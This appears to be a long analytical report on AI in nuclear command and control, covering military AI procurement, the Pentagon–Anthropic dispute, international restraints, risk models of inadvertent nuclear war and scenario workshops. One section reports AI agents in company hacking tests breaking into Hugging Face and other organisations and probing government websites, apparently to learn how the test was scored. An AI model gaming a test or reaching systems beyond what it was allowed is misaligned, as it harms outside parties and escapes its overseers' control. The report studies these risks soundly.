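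The four parallel contracts of 2025 are the usual remedy for dependence on a single supplier, because a ministry with four suppliers can lose one and still have three. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, cites them as a sign that the military can absorb losses that no business would accept. The contracts give less protection against dependence on the systems around the model. Contractors build a supplier's model into their own products, so a ministry that wants to remove it has to find it in other companies' software too.

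In targeting, a faster pace of work can become routine. The best-known case comes from Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, that the army adopted it after a check found it wrong in about one case in ten, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. No independent investigator has inspected the system, so all three numbers remain unverified.

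Sullivan also repeats the well-known figure that Lavender and a second system, Habsora (the "Gospel"), helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. That number is second-hand too, and he calls the systems' real performance unknown and hotly debated. His legal point does not depend on the exact figures. Under the proportionality rule, commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time, so a longer list of lawful targets can raise total civilian deaths even if no single strike breaks the rule.

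If a force approves 100 targets a day and checks each for 20 seconds, the checks take one officer 33 minutes. Checks of 20 minutes each would take 33 hours, or roughly four officers working full shifts. An army could easily provide them, so staffing can't be the main obstacle to restoring a slower review. The more likely obstacle is that commanders start to plan around the faster pace and then see a longer check as a loss of firepower. Nobody has reported that Israel uses its Lavender targeting system for nuclear targeting, but the same habit could form in a nuclear warning centre, where planners have already spent decades using the minutes they save to create faster launch options.

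Budget law can also make a choice hard to reverse. Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the American armed forces and authorises their spending. Plummer argues that its early provisions on AI will "harden quickly", and uses the definition of "trustworthy" as an example. Each possible definition would create offices with budgets to defend. If engineers define the word, money will go to testing and protection against tampering. If the troops who use the systems define it, money will go to interfaces and reliability in battle. If policy officials and lawyers define it, money will go to explainable outputs and human control.

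This is plausible, but Plummer gives no example of such a provision becoming entrenched, and Congress can change course every year. Still, an existing clause survives if nobody acts, while removing it takes votes and attention. This also helps preserve restraints on military AI. The act for fiscal year 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A president cannot repeal that provision alone, but it is only a statement of policy.

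Secrecy can hide the evidence that would justify changing a military AI programme. Sullivan contrasts military AI, whose failures can stay secret, with a chatbot that invents legal citations, which the judge notices. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which orders faster adoption across the department, has classified annexes, and American law lets the government withhold state secrets from courts. An official who wants to cancel a system has to show that it fails, but the people who hold the data are often the ones who bought the system. Secrecy can also hide success. Military researchers attribute about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, so a good AI system could plausibly do better than people did, but outsiders would be unable to tell.

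Competition puts pressure on armed forces and arms makers to shorten testing. Sullivan quotes the AI Acceleration Strategy's claims that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The strategy also orders a review of funding for exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI". An officer who keeps AI out of an exercise until it has had another year of trials may therefore lose funding for the exercise. Ukraine attracts foreign arms makers with a programme called Test in Ukraine, whose organisers advertise that companies need not wait months for testing permits. This may well be the right choice for a country under invasion, but the foreign firms take home designs tested only in that war, and their later customers may face very different conditions.

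### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's military contracts had excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people inside the United States. The company enforced these limits through contract terms and safeguards in Claude, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove both limits and allow any lawful use.

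Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands on 26 February. He wrote that the best current AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and could not exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Anthropic also said that the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the company's two concerns.

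The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called its demand "a simple, commonsense request" that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he said of operational decisions, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms". He threatened to end the partnership and declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a firm's products out of defence contracts.

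The Pentagon carried out the threat on 3 March, when Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Two courts then reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first law, whose definition of supply chain risk concerns an "adversary". The judge saw no meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

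On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority was persuaded by Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and by Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. That claim appears to conflict with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. In Anthropic's favour, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the company had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could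 manipulate the model after delivery.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

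The dispute is evidence against the Pentagon being locked in to one supplier, since its leaders wanted to leave, had the authority to do so, and acted. But leaving took time. Sullivan reports that the military was still using Claude less than a day after labelling Anthropic a risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the Pentagon gave itself until 30 September, almost seven months after the formal determination, to end all activities involving the company, and asked contractors to certify that they were not using its products. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met this deadline. It was also replacing only a supplier. Giving up large AI models altogether would be a much harder test of lock-in, and the Pentagon has shown no wish to try it.

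The dispute is more worrying as a test of restraint. A limit in a supplier's contract constrains a government only while it wants that supplier, and the appeals court's ruling lowers the legal risk of replacing one that insists on limits. Other companies will notice what this cost Anthropic, which estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. But the Pentagon has a serious argument. Software that refuses an order during an operation could get people killed, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its forces fight. Both sides' concerns are reasons to put such limits in law, where changing suppliers would not remove them.

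### Restraints and whom they bind

International restraints on military AI are mostly statements of intent, and no treaty deals specifically with AI in NC3.

| Restraint | Whom it covers | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear use, 2024 | United States and China | None | No known withdrawal, and no added detail |
| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | States that endorse it, which do not include China or Russia | None | No known withdrawal |
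| REAIM summits, since 2023 | States that endorse each document | None | Third summit in February 2026 |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | All UN members, as a recommendation | None | 163 states in support |
| Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | The convention's 128 parties | None unless they agree on a protocol | Extended to 2028 |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | United States and China | No binding text published | Governments still setting up the channel in November |

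In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is the only one of these agreements that two nuclear-armed rivals made specifically about nuclear weapons. Like other promises of human approval, it covers only the final decision. It includes no way to check compliance, and Russia has made no comparable public pledge.

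Later statements by the two governments have been broader and vaguer. On 19 November 2026 Xi told President Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The same day, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

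Both men also signed a declaration with Putin that day. It repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for them. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the other points as UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts, none of which concerns AI. Putin said that nobody would have to comply.

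The US political declaration, the country's widest agreement on military AI, asks states to test military AI, train its users and keep commanders responsible. A February 2023 draft also called for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped this clause from the version that states later endorsed. A year later, it affirmed a narrower nuclear commitment with China.

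REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action, which China did not endorse. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about a third of the countries present signed the final document, but the United States and China did not. Before that meeting, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarised five regional consultations for the UN's disarmament research institute. Participants worried about escalation between nuclear-armed states and wanted practical tools for buying and testing systems more than further principles. Many states preferred to hold such discussions inside the UN.

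The UN's record suggests that binding rules would take a long time to agree there. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, shows broad support in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could produce a binding protocol, but it works by consensus, so any country can block one. Before the Convention's November 2026 meeting, seven states, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. According to Associated Press, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak wording. Two more years may matter a great deal if these weapons are still uncommon because, as with MIRV flight tests, states can agree on limits more easily before their forces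 depend on the technology.

The states most willing to accept limits on AI in nuclear weapons are those that have no such weapons. In December 2026, at the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 states called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons fully under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu-language report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). The existence of these restraints does not show whether any of them would hold across many different futures.

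### AI agents that reached outside systems

AI could also cause an international crisis that no ministry had planned for. Several times in 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that companies were testing reached real systems outside the tests. In July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

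Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

A foreign government targeted in this way could easily have suspected a state, because hundreds of intruders working together usually indicate an organisation with a budget. Tracing them would have led to an American company that also sells AI to the American armed forces. Intelligence agencies would be unlikely to suspect the apparent motive, curiosity about a test score. If the target had been a ground station for warning satellites, the intrusion might have looked like preparation for a nuclear strike.

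An honest denial might also have come too late. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If another government had asked Washington that week whether it was responsible, American officials could have denied ordering an attack, but they could not have explained who was behind it. No government is known to have mistaken any of these incidents for a state attack, and none of the incidents is known to have touched a military command system. RAND has nevertheless built a crisis exercise around an attack by AI agents.

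The United States and China announced a channel for such cases in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term), and the Chinese government promised one for "AI incidents". The quoted passages do not specify what counts as an incident, whether military systems are included, or how quickly a government has to report one.

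Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November that the United States and China were establishing the channel so that each could promptly warn the other. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected to advance the talks in Shenzhen that month. There is no public confirmation that the planned exchange took place or that the channel works. The two countries' rivalry also continued. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

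A working channel would still depend on what the companies know and how soon they report it. Even with a perfect line between Washington and Beijing in July, the United States would have had nothing certain to pass on until a week after the break-in ended. For the channel to be useful in the few hours a crisis might allow, companies would have to detect escaped agents quickly and be required to tell their own government at once.

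## Probability models of accidental nuclear war

To estimate the probability of accidental nuclear war, analysts split it into the events that would have to come before it, estimate the chance of each and combine the estimates. Some of those events have never happened, so the final number is not very reliable. The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions the number depends on. For example, a faster line between Washington and Beijing would make accidental war less likely only if slow communication is a large part of the danger, and a model lets analysts examine that claim.

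*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent launches. A launch is accidental if safeguards fail and a weapon is launched without an order from leaders, and inadvertent if leaders order it because they wrongly believe they are under attack. The paper models inadvertent war, which is also the danger that AI in warning systems mainly affects.

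### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its causes. Suppose the disaster is a launch in response to a false alarm. It requires a false alarm *and* a decision to launch, so the analyst multiplies the two chances. The false alarm could come from a radar *or* a satellite, so the analyst adds those. In an invented case, the radar has a 2% chance of a serious false alarm in a given year, the satellite has a 3% chance, and a leader would launch in response to one alarm in a hundred. The risk is then about 5% × 1%, or 1 in 2,000 a year. (Adding slightly overstates the total, because both sensors could fail in the same year, but for rare events this hardly matters.)

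An event tree starts from a trigger and traces what could follow. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, sketch one that begins when an AI system "hallucinates", reporting a threat that does not exist. Other systems may correct the error automatically. If they don't, operators may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If they also fail, someone drafts strike recommendations in response to the false threat. The probability that the trigger leads to war is the probability that every safeguard fails.

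Fault trees suit a known disaster with many possible causes, while event trees suit a new component whose effects nobody has traced. Both implicitly assign zero probability to any cause the analyst did not think of. For example, an analyst in 1978 could easily have missed the possibility of a training scenario running on NORAD's live computers, which happened in 1979.

### False alarms between the United States and Russia

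Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree from the American warning procedure. When one sensor reports a possible missile, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor agrees, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who has to decide before incoming warheads could disrupt a coordinated response. Barrett and colleagues assume Russia's procedure is similar enough to treat as the same.

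In their tree, an ordinary false alarm can lead to war by passing all three stages. During a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor can also lead to war if officers cannot explain it in time. The tree also includes nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country, but it contributes far less than ordinary false alarms.

The alarm data come from the American system between 1977 and 1983. Officers held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year, and either no Threat Assessment Conferences or two. Barrett and colleagues treat alarms as random events with a constant average rate. If the rate is *x* a year, the chance of at least one alarm in *t* years is

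1 − exp(−*xt*).

They use a similar formula for the time pressure. If officers take *y* minutes on average to explain an alarm and have *w* minutes to do it, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is

exp(−*w*/*y*).

In the model, the most likely value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. At that value, about 1% of alarms would stay unresolved with 16 minutes available, 4% with 11 minutes, and 75% with one minute. The one-minute case matters because a missile from a submarine near the coast leaves Russian leaders a minute at most in the model, and often effectively no time.

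The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a leader who receives a convincing false warning will launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Yeltsin did not launch. They start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then update on the evidence. After *n* cases without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). The one peacetime case gives an average of one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so the average there is one in two. These figures reflect a lack of data and are not a finding that presidents would launch half the time.

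Their most likely value for the chance of a crisis starting in a given year is 2%, which counts only the Cuban Missile Crisis in fifty years, and their maximum is 6%. They put the length of a crisis at 13 to 30 days.

Running the model 10,000 times with different inputs gave an average risk of inadvertent war of 2% a year. The median was 0.9%, and the middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe a warning outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a range of 0.001% to 5%. The two averages imply that crises account for about half of the risk, although with the inputs above the two countries would spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in crisis.

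Four inputs widened these ranges most: how long leaders have to decide, how many alarms reach a Threat Assessment Conference, whether the apparent attack comes from land or a submarine, and how likely leaders are to launch. Barrett and colleagues also used the model to compare remedies. If both countries convincingly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If only one did, it would fall to 0.5%, about the same as if both secretly took their forces off alert half the time. These comparisons are probably more reliable than the totals, because an error in, for example, the chance of a crisis affects both of the estimates being compared.

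In the model, cutting the rate of false alarms reduced the estimated risk by less than one would expect. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that officers dismiss them, so the estimated chance that any given alarm reaches the president goes up. This increase is a misleading statistical effect of thin data, but real officers might also take an alarm more seriously if they rarely saw one.

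There is little historical evidence to test the model against. Barrett and colleagues counted 37 years without an inadvertent war, which rules out only annual risks above 8% at 95% confidence. The alarm counts were already three decades old in 2013, and NORAD had stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues think they probably overestimated the chance of a crisis, but they also warn that the model leaves out many ways a war could start.

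Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, had earlier put the risk of nuclear war between the two countries from all causes at around 1% a year. Barrett and colleagues later found about the same median for false alarms alone, so at least one figure is probably wrong. Hellman has since argued for estimating the risk only to the nearest factor of ten, or even more roughly, and considers 10% a year almost surely too high. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, extended the fault-tree approach to 14 interrelated scenarios. The broader model is less likely to leave something out, but it requires more guessed probabilities.

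### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the probability directly. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a separate sample of 401 members of the American public. These are equivalent to roughly 0.26%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year over about twenty years.

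The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 1% to 18.5%. Participants worked for a median of nine hours each, but a third gave at least one set of answers that contradicted itself or their written reasons. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

Williams and colleagues also used Barrett and colleagues' definition of inadvertent war, so the two sets of results are fairly comparable. The median expert estimated a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent detonation by 2030, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.1%. The fault tree's median of 0.9% a year implies a chance of between 4% and 5% over the same period, for the United States and Russia alone. The survey covered every country, so its estimates should have been higher. Either the fault tree overestimates the risk,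 perhaps because it assigns even odds to launch decisions when their probability is unknown, or the forecasters underestimate it. Superforecasters deserve some weight because they have been right about other things, but nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear war.

Forecasts also depend heavily on which event is being forecast and when. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, 79 specialists gave a median probability of 20% for a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, an outcome with an 80% probability under that forecast. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, and considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation.

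### An invented example

The dispute over AI is easier to follow with a small model. All of its numbers are invented. A country's warning system produces two serious false alarms a year. Each has a 1% chance of staying unresolved in the time available and a 5% chance of coming while a crisis is under way. If an alarm is unresolved during a crisis, there is a 10% chance that the country's leader launches. The risk is therefore

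2 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000 a year. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Case | False alarms a year | Unresolved in time | During a crisis | Leader launches | Risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI halves the alarms, but deadlines shorten | 1 | 3% | 5% | 10% | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| AI halves the alarms and gains time | 1 | 0.33% | 5% | 10% | 0.17 in 10,000 |
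| No AI, but alarms cluster in crises | 2 | 1% | 20% | 10% | 4 in 10,000 |

If AI halves the number of false alarms but shorter deadlines triple the share that stays unresolved, the risk rises by 50%. A ministry that counted only false alarms would wrongly report that the risk had halved.

Under the formula that Barrett and colleagues use, shortening the deadline by less than four minutes is enough to triple the share of alarms left unresolved. If explaining an alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average, a 1% unresolved share corresponds to a deadline of about 16 minutes, and a 3% share to about 12. Gaining four minutes would cut the share to a third. The share depends on the ratio *w*/*y*, so if deadlines shrink by a quarter, AI has to cut checking time by a quarter to keep the share from rising.

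However, the formula may overstate the benefit of extra time. It assumes that an alarm that has already gone unresolved for some time is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one, and Barrett and colleagues had little data to support this. If some alarms would take officers an hour to resolve, four more minutes would help little with those.

The calculation needs the share of false alarms that occur during crises. This equals 5%, the share of time spent in crisis, only if false alarms are unrelated to politics. They probably cluster in crises, when both sides move missiles and hold exercises, and one may jam the other's sensors. Barrett and colleagues also report that NORAD gave intelligence about rising tension the same weight as a satellite or a radar, and regarded any two of the three as enough for high confidence. In a crisis, one faulty sensor could therefore produce high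 confidence, which normally takes two. NORAD was also prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack. If 20% of false alarms occur in crises, the original risk estimate quadruples, even with the same equipment.

### Whether AI raises or lowers the risk

People who think AI makes nuclear war more likely tend to base their arguments on different numbers in this calculation, and some focus on the deadline. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) claims that AI-enabled guidance lets hypersonic gliders steer around sensors and get closer before anyone detects them, leaving leaders less than ten minutes. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to nine would raise the unresolved share in the formula from 1% to about 8%. But submarines close to the coast already leave almost no time, so gliders would make the most difference to a country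 that now worries mainly about land-based missiles.

Automation bias affects the last number, the chance of a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), a Texas National Security Review roundtable article, cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. It would be especially hard to know how much to trust a warning system, because its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks. If trust in the software raised the chance of a launch from 10% to 20%, it would cancel the benefit of halving the number of alarms.

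AI could also threaten second-strike forces, the weapons a country expects to have left to retaliate with after an attack. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers, and sensor networks could detect submarines in narrow waters. A government that expects to lose its missiles if it waits has a reason to launch sooner. In a RAND paper summarised by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), Barrett recommends that the United States consider visible changes to its forces to make them less threatening to Russia's. Barrett also urges the United States to do what it can to keep Russia from activating the Dead Hand.

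However, Horowitz gives reasons to expect AI to do no harm or even to help. Armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control over their most destructive weapons. Tired or badly trained people cause accidents too. Software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Mobile launchers are much easier to find than to destroy, because an attacker has to track many at once, pass on their positions and hit them before they move. Small underwater drones lack power and have trouble communicating, and watching even a few narrow sea passages would take enormous numbers of sensors. Uncrewed craft that can stay out for months might even make retaliation more certain for a country with few weapons, and so reduce the pressure to launch early.

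AI Frontiers argues most forcefully that no government will hand a launch decision to a machine, because leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Armed forces buy AI to find moving targets in fast conventional wars, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. There is no data from past nuclear wars to train a system on, and an enemy could try to fool it. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions.

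This is a good argument against the fear that a machine will launch nuclear weapons on its own, but it is less convincing as a prediction for every government. Soviet planners designed a fully automatic version of Perimeter before apparently rejecting it, and Horowitz concedes that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons is "a large caveat". Published requests for proposals are also poor evidence of a country's most secret projects.

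Refusing to delegate the launch to AI also leaves most of the calculation unchanged, because every row of the table already has a person at the last step. According to Saltini and Pan, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, saw a use for AI in the earlier steps, automating data collection and speeding up processing. AI Frontiers is sceptical about machines launching missiles, but it would probably not object to the point that keeping a person at the last step changes little, since it expects AI to make war more likely by fuelling arms races, spreading deception and shortening deadlines.

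Horowitz tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that trust in a technology changes over time. People trust a new technology too much. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves, much as Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loaders to better rifles. Eventually their trust matches its performance. On this view AI is most dangerous early on, but excessive distrust is also risky because officers might ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz still expects insecure nuclear powers to accept riskier automation, and names North Korea and Pakistan as possible cases.

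It is doubtful that trust in nuclear warning systems will come to match their performance, because officers can learn from experience how often a system raises false alarms but not how well it detects real attacks. Horowitz and a colleague have also found that people who know little about AI are the most prone to overconfidence in it. Training can help warning officers, but the president, who makes the decision, has probably had the least training.

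Expert opinion offers only indirect evidence. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought an AI risk assessment would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, while the median superforecaster thought 7%. No participant in the analysis thought it would increase the risk. That suggests many of them see AI as part of the problem, though a fifth of the experts expected the assessment to make no difference. Participants were less worried about second-strike forces than much of the literature would suggest. Learning that missile submarines had become easier to detect would leave the median forecast unchanged.

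The evidence is too thin to say whether AI has raised or lowered the risk, and Horowitz makes the same point about the nuclear field in general. The example gives some idea of what to measure. Better sensors that don't change deadlines should reduce the risk, but software that leads a government to plan for a faster launch could easily increase it, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

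### A ceiling on the risk of launch

Saltini and Pan want governments to set a limit on the risk of nuclear war instead of relying on promises of human control. They suggest that the United States and China agree that AI should not increase that risk, and then adopt a measurable target, such as an accidental launch risk below 1 in 10 million a year. Each country could meet the target in its own way. If a configuration of AI and other systems exceeded the limit, the country would have to remove the riskiest uses or strengthen the safeguards.

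The idea of a numerical risk target comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators began to quantify the risks of reactor accidents in 1975, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. They came to prefer such targets partly because new reactor designs made older, detailed rules obsolete. Saltini and Pan expect AI to make any detailed rules for nuclear command obsolete too.

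Applying such a ceiling would take a great deal of information. Each government would need a list of every system that feeds its warning and launch procedures, how often each one fails, and the chance that several fail together. It would also need an estimate of how its leader behaves under pressure. To convince a rival that it was under the ceiling, it would have to reveal much of this to outsiders, although the same details would help an enemy plan an attack. The two sides would also have to decide whether the ceiling applies to each country or to the world, and whether deliberate interference by hackers counts as an accident.

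Existing systems would almost certainly exceed the proposed ceiling if the published models are even roughly right. Barrett and colleagues' median risk estimate is 90,000 times the ceiling, and even the lowest figure in their ranges, 1 in 100,000 a year, is 100 times too high. A government could reject the model, conclude that its present arrangements are unacceptable with or without AI, or adopt the weaker goal of not increasing the risk, which can be discussed without agreeing on the total.

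Nobody could verify a ceiling of 1 in 10 million a year by waiting to see whether a launch occurs. As a rule of thumb, after *n* years without an event, we can be 95% confident only that the annual risk is below about 3/*n*. Confirming the ceiling would therefore take about 30 million years without a launch. Reactor engineers have a similar problem, so they test parts that fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured, such as pumps and valves, and combine the results in a fault tree.

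Parts of a warning system can be treated the same way. To bring the risk in the invented example down to 1 in 10 million a year through better checking alone, the share of unresolved alarms would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 simulated alarms without a failure. Software could run through them quickly, but a human crew that spent 16 minutes on each would need 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. A large organisation could divide that work among many crews, but could hardly repeat it for every update. People who know they are in a simulator may also behave differently from people who think missiles are coming.

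Testing would still not establish the other numbers, because no trial can show how a particular president would react in a real crisis or how often crises will occur. A ministry whose total came out too high could therefore lower its assumed chance of a launch until the system passed. Saltini and Pan recognise that their method handles human and organisational failures badly, and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

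That seems right about attempting the estimate but too optimistic about setting a ceiling on the probability of war. Working through a fault tree would force a government to find the places where one program feeds two supposedly independent checks, and to notice when an upgrade has left its leader four minutes less to decide. Limits on those things would be cruder than a limit on the probability of war and would need revision as the technology changed. But while nobody can inspect a probability of 1 in 10 million, an inspector with access could see whether a warning centre still keeps its radar and satellite data on separate screens.

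## Expert workshops that map decisions to future worlds

Inspections and fault trees cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Workshops are one way to find others. Organisers bring together military officers, officials, engineers and scholars, describe several possible futures, and ask which decisions would lead to each. They get a list of decision points, usually without probabilities.

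### From two uncertainties to four worlds

A workshop of this type usually goes through six steps.

1. The organisers choose a question and a date, such as how AI will have changed nuclear stability by 2030.
2. They list the forces that could affect the answer and pick two that are both important and hard to predict. (An important force that everyone can predict belongs in every scenario, so it can't separate one from another.)
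3. They choose two contrasting outcomes for each force and cross them, which gives four combinations.
4. They write a short account of the world that each combination would produce.
5. The participants work back from each world to the present, listing the decisions and events that would have had to happen.
6. They choose signposts that would show which world is approaching.

Step 5 is a form of backcasting, in which people start from a future, however strange, and explain how it came about. This helps because people who reason forwards tend to extend present trends. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean working back from a future that planners want. It also advises planners to separate the steps their own government controls from those it can only influence.

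*AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes the fullest public exercise of this type on nuclear command. IST, an American think tank, brought more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society figures to Washington on 10 April 2025. The two uncertainties it had chosen to define the future worlds were how far AI will enter the world's NC3 systems and how strong the international norms and agreements on its use there will be. Participants examined these worlds with three uses of AI in mind: strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (changing target lists as new intelligence arrives).

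| | Strong norms | Weak norms |
|---|---|---|
| AI deep in NC3 | AI Stability Zone | AI Arms Race |
| AI mostly kept out | Human-Controlled Stability | No exact match; IST's fourth world is Asymmetric Instability, where some states use AI heavily and others hold back |

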